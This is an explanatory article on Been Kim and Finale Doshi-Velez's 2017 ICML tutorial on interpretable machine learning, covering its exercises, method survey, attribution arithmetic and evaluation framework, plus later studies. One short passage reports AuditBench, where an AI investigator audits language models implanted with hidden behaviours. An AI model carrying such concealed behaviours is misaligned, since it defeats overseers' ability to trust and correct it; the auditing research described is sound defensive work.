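# The ICML 2017 Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning by Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez

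## The tutorial and what its slides contain

Interpretable machine learning research aims to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. These models learn their rules from example data rather than from a programmer, and many make accurate predictions for reasons that a doctor, a loan applicant or even the model's developer cannot follow. In August 2017, Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez gave a tutorial on the subject in Sydney at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. They asked when people need explanations of a model, which methods produce them, and how to tell whether an explanation is good.

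An ICML tutorial is a long lecture on one area of research, held just before the main conference. In the *Call For Tutorials* (2017), ICML's organisers asked for topics that would interest a substantial part of the audience, and planned nine two-hour sessions for 6 August. Kim and Doshi-Velez had a morning slot, from 8:45 to 11:00 if ICML's online schedule is converted from US Pacific to Sydney time. ICML's *Tutorials* page lists Kim as the presenter. Kim was a research scientist at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group, and had finished a doctoral thesis on interactive and interpretable models in 2015, according to Kim's website. Doshi-Velez was an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard, whose research group worked on machine learning for health care.

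Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) told the audience at the start of their slide deck, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that its contents came largely from their own paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In this position paper, they set out what interpretability is, when people need it and how researchers should evaluate it, but report no new experiments. They posted it on 28 February 2017, less than three weeks before the deadline for tutorial proposals, as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, and changed the title within days. A later version became a chapter in a Springer book.

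The two works overlap more in their arguments than in their contents. The tutorial adds an audience exercise, quizzes and a survey of methods that takes up some fifty of about 125 slides. The slides open with the example of a hospital model that had learned a dangerous rule about asthma, and with a chart of the rising number of papers on interpretability. The exercise comes next, followed by the reasons for wanting explanations, the survey, and the evaluation of explanations.

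### Basic terms

A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's record into a probability of death. Each item in the input, such as age or blood pressure, is called an input feature. To train a model, a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of examples.

Some models are short enough to read. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The reader starts at the top, takes the branch that matches each answer, and finds the prediction at the end of the path. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader tries in order until one applies. Researchers call a deep neural network a black box because it passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, often with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can learn why it produced an output by reading those numbers.

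For black boxes they turn to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish these from interpretable models, whose decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to understand. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but add that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known interpretable version.

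### The decision-tree exercise

Kim and Doshi-Velez used an audience exercise to test the suggestion, which they put on a slide with the line "Can we go home now?", that everybody should simply use decision trees instead of black boxes. Everyone saw the same input and the same tree, and had to follow the tree to one of four answers ("Right", "Left", "Clap!" or "Stomp") and perform it. The practice tree had three questions, about an animal and a conference. The input then grew to five features (ICML, 2017, Australia, kangaroo, sunny), and the trees grew to ten questions and then to more than twenty, several of which concerned the year, with cut-offs between 1990 and 2020.

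With the largest tree on the screen, the audience was also asked whether anyone could explain the system's overall logic, and whether anyone could guess which feature was more important, meaning that the tree would use it for more of the examples. A patient reader can trace one input through a tree of that size, but describing the whole tree is much harder because the reader has to hold all the paths in mind at once and know how many examples follow each.

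The slides are headed "Experiment", but they contain no response times or error rates, so the exercise is better seen as a demonstration. It is also somewhat unfavourable to trees, because kangaroos and sunshine have no sensible connection with clapping, whereas a doctor reading a tree about pneumonia can check each branch against medical knowledge.

Rule lists also become hard to follow as they grow. Kim and Doshi-Velez began with a list of three lines (if sunny and hot, go swimming; else if sunny and cold, go skiing; else go to work) and extended it to thirteen. Under line twelve, a person whose code is running watches television, but that line applies only if all eleven earlier conditions fail. If only the first six are known to fail, someone with running code and a paper deadline goes to work, unless a new *Doctor Who* is out, in which case they watch television.

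A rule set drops the ordering, so any one of several conditions is enough to trigger the outcome, as in "if sunny and hot, or cloudy and hot, go to the beach; otherwise work". This is clear with two conditions, but the next slide has fifteen, which make a dense paragraph. Few readers will notice that "sunny and thirsty and bored" is redundant because "sunny and bored" also appears further down.

Kim and Doshi-Velez concluded from this that interpretability means "knowing enough for your downstream tasks", that is, for whatever the person wants to do with the model. It does not require understanding every detail of the model for every input, which nobody can do. They labelled this conclusion the key point of the opening. They added that trees, lists and sets may well suit a particular case, but they objected to treating any class of models as readable at every size. Researchers at the time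 often assumed this when they presented a new algorithm for rule lists or sparse models as interpretable because of its type.

### Methods for use before and during model building

The survey sorts methods by whether they apply before, during or after building a model. Kim and Doshi-Velez warned that the groups overlap and that the list is not exhaustive. The discussion of most families of methods ends with a multiple-choice quiz on which option is not a limitation, so the other options list that family's weaknesses.

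Before building a model, people can study the data by visualizing it or picking out examples. The slides illustrate this with MMD-critic, a 2016 method by Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo. It first selects prototypes, data points that together resemble the whole collection, and then criticisms, data points from regions that the prototypes represent poorly. In a set of dog photographs, the prototypes might be ordinary standing and sitting dogs, and a criticism might be a dog in a costume. The method compares the prototypes with the data using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that can be calculated from samples alone. The calculation compares the average similarity of points within each sample with the average similarity of points across the two samples. The slides include no quiz for this group of methods. The methods are limited because the examples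 describe the data, and two models trained on the same data can still behave differently.

For people who can choose what kind of model to build, the survey lists rules first, along with models that treat features one at a time. The output of a generalized additive model, for example, is a sum of curves, one per feature, which a reader can inspect separately. The quiz covers two weaknesses of rules. They may be harder to read than their reputation suggests, since a complicated pattern can need a very deep tree. They also help only if the original features mean something to the reader, so a short rule about the brightness of one pixel explains nothing.

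Case-based models explain a decision by citing similar cases, for example by recommending a treatment to a patient because it worked for similar patients. Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah's Bayesian Case Model (2014) sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real member and the features that matter for it. Given recipes, it represents one cluster by a taco, with salsa, sour cream and avocado as the important ingredients, and another by a basic crepe, with flour and egg. The method finds the clusters, the examples and the important features jointly. It works poorly when no member of a cluster is representative, and people may also overgeneralize from a single example.

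Sparse models use few of the available features, typically by setting most of the weights in a formula to zero. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' Graph-sparse LDA (2015) applies the idea to medical diagnoses, which form a hierarchy in which epilepsy, for example, sits above its narrower forms. Diagnoses from distant branches may occur together because they share a cause, and the model describes a type of patient through a few such shared concepts instead of a long list of diagnosis codes. The quiz illustrates two difficulties: some learned patterns have no sparse form, and sometimes factors make sense only as a group. Kim and Doshi-Velez also quote Alex Freitas's warning that sparsity alone does not make a model interpretable.

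In a monotonic model, the output can move in only one direction as a chosen feature rises. The builder of a house-price model might require that extra floor area never lowers the estimate, but a user would still not know how much it adds. Maya Gupta and colleagues (2016) imposed such constraints on functions fitted over a grid. The tutorial has no quiz on this family either.

### Sensitivity analysis and the profit quiz

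The simplest way to study an existing model is sensitivity analysis, which means changing something and watching how the output changes. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) approximate the model near one input with a simple linear function, while Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) estimate which training images most affected a given classification. For image models, the result is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. Many of these methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. They belong to a wider class of methods called feature attributions, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output.

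Gradients seem an obvious choice for this, and Kim and Doshi-Velez let an imagined listener say so before setting a piece of arithmetic. Profit *e* is the product of the number of books bought (*a*), the price of a book (*p*) and a currency rate (*c*). (The product is really turnover, but they call it profit.) In 2016 it is 4 × 1 × 3 = 12, and in 2017 it is 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, an increase of 28. How much of the increase is due to each factor? The natural approach is to change one factor and leave the others at their 2016 values:

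- books alone: (5 − 4) × 1 × 3 = 3
- price alone: 4 × (2 − 1) × 3 = 12
- currency alone: 4 × 1 × (4 − 3) = 4

These add up to 19. "Where is my 9?" reads the last slide of the quiz.

The missing 9 comes from factors that changed together. Each factor rose by 1, so the 2017 profit is (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) × (3 + 1). Multiplying out the brackets gives the old profit of 12, the three separate effects, and four further terms:

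- books and price together: 1 × 1 × 3 = 3
- books and currency together: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1
- price and currency together: 4 × 1 × 1 = 4
- all three together: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

For instance, the extra book sold at the higher price, and neither the count of books nor the price produced that gain alone. A feature attribution contains one number per feature and none for joint effects like this. A method must either leave them out, as the one-at-a-time calculation does, or divide them among the features by some convention.

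Kim and Doshi-Velez credited the idea of the quiz to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), but an earlier form of the example appears in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011). There, a firm buys goods abroad and spends *a* × *p* × *c*, where *a* also rises from 4 to 5. Sun and Sundararajan took the slopes at the final values instead of the initial ones, so the shares added up to too much instead of too little. They came to 130.5, though the expenditure had risen by only 86. Sun and Sundararajan gave the name *completeness* to the requirement that the shares add up to the total change.

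Sundararajan and colleagues met that requirement with a method called integrated gradients. It needs a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image, and it moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, adding up the gradients along the way. With 2016 as the baseline, it divides the whole increase in profit:

| Factor | 2016 | 2017 | Increase if only this factor changes | Share under integrated gradients |
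|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (*a*) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5⅓ |
| Price (*p*) | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15⅚ |
| Currency (*c*) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6⅚ |
| Total | | | 19 | 28 |

For a plain product like this one, the result is the same as splitting each joint effect equally among the factors involved. Sun and Sundararajan proved that this agreement between two standard ways of sharing credit holds only for a limited class of functions. For other functions, both methods can satisfy completeness and still disagree. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where one rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the number that ends at 1. The other method, which averages over all the orders in which the numbers could change, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues described preferring either answer as somewhat subjective. Completeness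 therefore accounts for the missing 9 but doesn't determine how to divide it among the factors.

Plain gradients also fail where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues described a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the output it produced.

The quiz on sensitivity methods lists other problems. An explanation may not be faithful to the model, and explanations of two nearby inputs may conflict. An altered input may be unlike anything in the data, so the model's response to it is little evidence of how it behaves in normal use. Testing combinations of changes also takes a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms partly because no empirical test they could think of could separate the model's errors from those of the attribution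 method. Their axioms make the attributions add up, but they don't establish whether a person who reads the attributions understands the model any better.

### Mimic models and hidden layers

A mimic model is a simple model that researchers train to copy a complex one. They first train the complex model on the data, then use its outputs as training examples for a smaller model, such as a decision tree. The quiz on mimic models lists three limitations, all of them real: a simpler equivalent may not exist, the copy may work differently from the original, and the copy may itself be unreadable. The second is the most troublesome for anyone who wants an explanation, because they can understand the copy completely and still be wrong about the model in use.

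The survey ends with the hidden layers of neural networks, the stages of calculation between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early success by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, whose work also appears in the slides. They found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and the deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. Kim and Doshi-Velez pointed out that such findings may not suggest any action. It was also unclear whether single neurons, whole layers or some other grouping were the most meaningful unit to study, and researchers often lacked images labeled in enough detail to match a neuron to a human concept.

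In 2017 this last topic filled a single slide of examples, but it has since become central to the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of higher-level ideas, 19% with mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs internally, and 18% with feature attribution and saliency maps. A paper could fall into more than one category. Much of the newer work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were applying them to models with billions of parameters.

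## What interpretability means and when it is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability in machine learning as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They took a dictionary definition of "interpret" and added "to a human", but did not define "explain" or "understandable". They wrote that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", since some philosophers treat an explanation as a logical proof from general laws and others as an account of a mechanism. They proposed to settle the matter by experiment. On this approach, if doctors catch more errors with one kind of explanation than with another, the first kind is better for that task.

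The definition makes interpretability depend on the reader, so a list of diagnosis codes may be interpretable to a clinician but not to a patient. It also doesn't specify how accurate an explanation has to be, so a simple explanation could seem to qualify even if the model works in some other way.

### Two objections to the definition

Lipton (2016) had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several distinct ideas, which fall into two groups. The first is transparency, or how the model works. A model may be transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or because the training procedure can be proved to always reach the same solution. The second is post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without showing how the model works. People explain their own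 decisions this way, since nobody can read the workings of a brain.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. Training a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, leads to a unique solution, but nobody can hold ten thousand weights in mind. The weights can also be misleading. Lipton pointed out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense.

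Doshi-Velez and Kim did not cite Lipton, but their text contains a partial reply. They wanted to judge an explanation by its quality alone, whether it is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. They also asked researchers to describe each application and method by a shared list of factors, such as how much time the user has. This allows for several kinds of interpretability and leaves it to experiments to show which kind helps with which task, but it does not make the term itself more precise.

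Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argued in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers usually invent an explanation algorithm without ever stating the problem it should solve, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of an "important" feature. In their example, one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second measurement records only the noise. If the quantity is 10 and the noise is 3, the measurements are 7 and 3, and a model that adds them gets the right answer. The model gives both measurements the same weight, although the second on its own carries no information about the quantity.

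Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable. For instance, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, assign importance to suppressors, so a doctor who sees age highlighted cannot tell whether age predicts the disease or only corrects another measurement.

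Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept part of this criticism. They also wanted to formalize notions of interpretability and started from what the user needs to do. Haufe and colleagues disagree with them about evidence. They consider human judgment insufficient because people may accept a wrong explanation, or reject a correct one that relies on a pattern they don't know. Measuring whether people perform a task better, instead of asking whether they like an explanation, partly addresses this concern, but it would not show whether age was a cause, a correlate or a correction.

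### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim traced the need for interpretability to what they called incompleteness in the formal statement of a problem. The slides use the word "underspecification" for the same idea. Their argument has three premises:

1. People cannot fully state some goals, such as safety, fairness or new knowledge, as an objective to optimize or a test to pass.
2. More data or a better algorithm cannot close this gap, because both serve the goal as stated.
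3. An explanation can make the effects of the gap visible to a person, who may notice what the formal statement left out.

People therefore have reason to want explanations when a problem is incompletely stated. Lipton had doubts about the word "interpretability", but he gave almost the same account of why people want it. He thought the demand arises when the formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model.

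The argument also implies that some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that this is the case when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples were ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance shows that high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. Ad servers are a less convincing example, because a system that maximizes clicks might show ads for well-paid jobs mostly to men, and the click rate would not reveal this harm.

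### The asthma rule

The slides begin by illustrating the argument with a hospital model that does not appear in the paper. In the 1990s, a project on cost-effective health care built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Kim and Doshi-Velez took the example from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues.

The rule was correct for the data. Doctors considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia especially at risk and treated them aggressively, so fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it might send these patients home without the treatment that had made them appear safe.

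The example supports the second premise most clearly. More records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, and a better algorithm would learn it more reliably. Testing the model on patients it had not seen would confirm the rule, because doctors had treated those patients aggressively too. But different data, such as records of who received which treatment, could help, so the premise holds only for more data of the same kind.

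The example also supports the third premise, since a doctor who reads the rule will see at once that something is wrong. It is weaker evidence for the first, because the incompleteness was an oversight that a reader could find and fix. Once someone notices the problem, they can state a better goal, such as predicting the risk of death under ordinary care, though that risk may be hard to estimate.

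### What incompleteness is not

Doshi-Velez and Kim used the example of a missile to distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A system that combines several sensor readings may not be able to locate the missile exactly, but it can quantify the uncertainty, for example as a 95% chance that the missile is within a certain area. Engineers can reason with that number, and better sensors will shrink the area. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size that no such number includes. For example, the pneumonia model could have predicted a low risk for asthmatic patients with high and statistically justified confidence.

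They also distinguished interpretability from other desirable qualities, including fairness, privacy and trust. A model can treat two groups equally even if it is a black box, and a readable rule can discriminate openly. People can trust a system without understanding it, as they do with collision-avoidance systems. Lipton added that if trust only means confidence in a model's accuracy, an accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. On a slide headed "Our cousins are not us", Kim and Doshi-Velez said that interpretability can help with such qualities until someone formalizes them, after which it may no longer be necessary.

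### Reasons for wanting an explanation

The paper and the slides each list five situations in which a problem is incomplete, but the lists differ:

| Reason | Illustration | Paper | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Nobody can fully define "knowledge" as an objective | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | Nobody can list every way in which a complex system may fail | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics | Numerical representations of words turned out to contain gender bias that nobody had intended | Yes | Yes, with legal duties |
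| Mismatched objectives | A clinical system optimizes cholesterol without asking whether patients will follow the treatment | Yes | Yes, with trade-offs |
| Trade-offs | Better privacy may mean worse predictions | Yes | Yes, with mismatched objectives |
| Debugging | A developer wants to know why a system fails | No | Yes |
| Legal duties | The law requires an explanation | Only in the introduction | Yes |

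The two additions are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't fit the argument well. A developer may have a clear objective, see that the system misses it, and not know why. A legal duty to explain a refused loan would remain even if the bank had specified its goals completely, because the applicant needs to understand the decision to contest it. Lipton observed that such an explanation should contain claims the applicant could show to be false. Incompleteness therefore accounts for many, but not all, of the reasons for wanting explanations.

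Trade-offs are a harder case. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that each objective may be fully specified, but the relationship between them may be unknown and may have to be decided case by case. In an example from the slides, a patient must choose among several antidepressants based on which side effects they are willing to risk. The formal problem leaves out the patient's preferences. But the patient mainly needs to know how likely each side effect is, and a table of probabilities would show that without explaining any model. An incomplete problem can therefore require human judgment without requiring interpretability.

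The slides also say that interpretability can be undesirable because people may game a system they understand. Lipton described how this happens with credit scores. An applicant can ask for a higher credit limit and keep spending the same amount, which lowers the ratio of debt to available credit. The score rises, although the applicant is no more able to repay a loan.

This case is somewhat difficult for the argument. Applicants can game the score because it measures something other than the ability to repay, and that kind of mismatch is supposed to make explanations desirable. Giving the explanation to a regulator or an auditor instead of the applicant reduces the conflict, but this isn't an option where the law gives applicants a right to an explanation. The argument is a reason to let somebody inspect the system, but not a basis for deciding who that should be.

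### How far people can formalize their goals

Doshi-Velez and Kim granted that researchers had already formalized some notions of fairness and privacy, and had then studied them rigorously without needing interpretability. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. The first premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about what people have formalized so far, and it applies to fewer cases as they formalize more.

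A bank that formally defines fairness as equal treatment of certain groups can still miss bias against a group it didn't consider. Someone also has to choose the definition. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes this choice as a moral decision for the public and its representatives, and remarks that AI systems are "forcing us to quantify our values".

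The 2017 paper calls explanations only one of the ways to expose gaps in a problem statement, and the 2021 article describes others. Its subject is accountability, which the two defined as being able to find out whether a system behaves as promised. Three of the options do not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning:

- **Openness about data and code.** If a company reveals that it trained a self-driving car only in sunny places, outsiders know that they should check its behaviour in snow. They do not yet know whether it is safe there.
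- **Measuring performance before and after release.** Monitoring can detect small disparities across thousands of loan decisions that a person reading individual explanations would miss. But somebody must decide in advance what to measure, and the figures may not show why a problem occurs.
- **Guarantees by design.** With a monotonic credit model, for example, a higher income never lowers the score. Such guarantees hold only while their assumptions do, and they can reduce accuracy.

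Monitoring and guarantees work best against problems that someone has already thought of. Kim and Doshi-Velez claimed that post-hoc methods have a particular advantage here because they help people find flaws they were not looking for, or "unknown unknowns". For instance, a developer might wonder why a model that detects cash machines highlights the person standing in front of one.

### Whether explanations reveal unsuspected flaws

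A year later, Kim helped test this idea directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The team trained image models to rely on spurious signals, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection with the task. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

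To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so, whichever signal was added. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model, using feature attributions, rankings of influential training images, and TCAV. TCAV, a method by Kim and others, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user.

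When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, attribution maps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The methods did much worse with the blur. They also gave false positives. Even for normal models, which ignored the tag, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 on hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dogs.

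In the harder condition, the signal was unknown, and a person saw only ordinary images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explanations gave no reliable warning, but their scores alone don't establish this. For three of the four attribution methods, maps from the spurious and normal models did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. However, someone who has only the flawed model can't make this comparison, and may not recognize its maps as a warning.

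The user study is better evidence on that point. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
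|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV is also limited as a way to find surprises, because the user must name a concept before the method can test it.

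Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained a classifier to judge, from an explanation alone, whether the model behind it was spurious. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, where guessing would give 50%. They also showed that the similarity scores of Adebayo and colleagues could barely separate an ideal attribution map from random noise. But the classifier learned from explanations of many models already labelled as spurious or not, and a person looking for an unknown flaw has no such labels.

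More recently, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the concern about false alarms. The study trained models to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, equally often on both in the second, and on neither in the third. Models trained on the first set relied on the watermark. They scored 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of models, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A developer who sees a highlighted watermark therefore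 learns little about whether the model depends on it.

A result in audio is more encouraging. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the moments that most influenced a sound classifier's output, had six AI models describe them, and used another model to find descriptions that recurred across 30 clips of a class. Four of their classifiers had learned a shortcut, such as recognizing applause by the laughter accompanying it. The method clearly identified three of the shortcuts, but described the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, only as "continuous sound". It identified none of the planted sounds for classifiers that had not learned to rely on them. Pooling many explanations may reveal what a single explanation does not, though the researchers did not test whether people unaware of the shortcuts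 would recognize them from the descriptions.

Interpretability tools have had mixed success with language models too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours. They found that tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but tools that only varied the prompts worked best. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on implanted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, and the same doubt applies to planted tags and watermarks.

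*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that explanations of single predictions cannot be useful for arbitrarily complex functions, even when an honest developer computes them perfectly. The third premise therefore holds as a claim about what explanations can do, but the experiments support using them to check a suspected flaw much more strongly than using them to discover an unsuspected one.

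### Models that are readable by design

Rudin (2018) went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that post-hoc explanation of black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. The asthma case favours her position because readers could see the dangerous rule in the model itself, without having to wonder whether an explanation was faithful.

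In their 2021 article, Kim and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that one could call readable models the "moral gold standard" for accountability in high-stakes situations. But they objected that these models cannot always match the accuracy of black boxes, particularly for images, and that a company may have to work with a model it already has. Their exercise with decision trees also shows that a readable kind of model can grow too large to read.

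Haufe and colleagues pointed out that even a short formula can mislead, because it may give weight to a suppressor variable. A reader can see exactly what a simple model computes, but not why the pattern exists in the data. The asthma rule was easy to read, but it did not include the aggressive treatment behind the pattern, so someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients had to supply that explanation.

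## Three ways to evaluate an explanation

In 2017, researchers who called a method interpretable seldom tested the claim in a way that allowed comparison. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two common approaches. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application, or a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others assumed that a class of models was interpretable and presented an algorithm for finding better models within that class. Both approaches relied largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

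They cited their own earlier papers as examples of both, and wrote on a slide about such work, "I had definitely also made these claims in my work!" They still saw some value in these habits. If people find a short rule list clear, that is some evidence that it is, because the list is meant for people to understand. But it doesn't show whether all rule lists are equally clear, whether five features are easier to take in than five typical examples, or whether a doctor and a scientist need the same thing.

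In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk based on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions". Wanting good predictions is reasonable but vague until someone decides whether it means, for instance, high average accuracy or few missed cases of a disease. Each concrete goal then suggests its own test.

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation: application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally-grounded. In the slides, they called these "application-based", "cognition-based" and "function-based", and placed them on a line from low cost and low validity (function-based) to high cost and high validity (application-based). One of the paper's examples, a decision tree that helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30, can illustrate all three. The tree has a depth of less than 4, so it needs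 at most three questions per patient.

### Application-grounded evaluation

In application-grounded evaluation, people, usually experts, do real work with the help of the explanation. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without the tree. If the whole task takes too long, they can do part of it or a simpler version, which also makes volunteers easier to find. Researchers measure the results of the work, such as errors caught, new facts discovered or discrimination avoided. For a system that gives homework hints, they measure how well students do on a later test.

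Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this approach to researchers with a concrete application in mind. They also asked for a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. In the pneumonia example, an experienced doctor could write a short note on each patient, and the researchers could compare how much the notes and the tree help, since a tree may be better than no help but much worse than the notes.

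Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) wrote in *Interpretability and Explainability* that this kind of evaluation, done correctly, arguably gives the strongest evidence of success. It is also the most expensive, since it requires experts' time and careful design, and its results are hard to compare across studies. If doctors at one hospital miss fewer cases with the tree, the researchers still don't know whether its brevity, its choice of questions or its wording made the difference. The tree also gives the doctors a prediction, which may have helped them more than the reasons for it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need another group of doctors who see only the prediction.

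### Human-grounded evaluation

Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended it for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They gave three examples of tasks:

- Forced choice: a person sees two explanations and picks the better one.
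- Forward simulation: a person sees an explanation and an input, and predicts the model's output.
- Counterfactual simulation: a person sees an explanation, an input and an output, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

With the pneumonia tree, a participant might choose between two versions, follow the tree for a 25-year-old with a fever, or say which answer would have to change for the tree to rule out pneumonia. In the two simulation tasks, the correct response is whatever the model would do, even if the model is wrong about the patient, so participants need no medical knowledge. The clapping and stomping at the start of the tutorial was a forward simulation, and Kim and Doshi-Velez showed the practice tree again when they reached this topic.

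Forced choice shows which explanation people prefer, but not whether they can use it. In forward simulation, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out, an explanation that gives away the output will earn a perfect score if participants can see it during the test. In the paper's experiments, participants saw explanations only while learning about the model, then predicted its outputs for new images without them. A decision tree gives away its output to anyone who follows it correctly, so a high score with the tree in view shows that people can follow it, but not that they have learned how the model behaves.

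Doshi-Velez and Kim also counted an older test of topic models as a form of forward simulation. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together. In the test, researchers add an unrelated word to one of the groups, and people who can spot it have probably understood what the group is about.

None of these tasks is enough by itself to show that the simplification kept what matters. A lay person who follows the pneumonia tree learns something new at every step, but a doctor may already know everything in it.

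### Functionally-grounded evaluation

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers calculate a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as the number of questions in a decision tree. In an example from Marcinkevičs and Vogt, researchers test a feature attribution method by hiding the parts of a handwritten digit that it ranks as most important, then measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that those parts affected the model's predictions.

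Evaluating an explanation by proxy costs little and needs no approval from an ethics board. Researchers can also try to optimize the proxy they choose, although this may be difficult. For example, the number of questions in a tree changes in whole steps, so there is no gradient to follow. Choosing the proxy is the larger problem. On one slide, Kim and Doshi-Velez asked whether "5 unit sparsity will save more patients than 10 unit sparsity", which researchers cannot determine by calculating sparsity.

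Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended proxies mainly for classes of models that researchers have already validated with people. Their two examples were making an interpretable kind of model more accurate and showing that one method produces sparser models than another. They noted that both examples assume someone has already run the human experiments. Such experiments support conclusions only about models of the sizes they tested.

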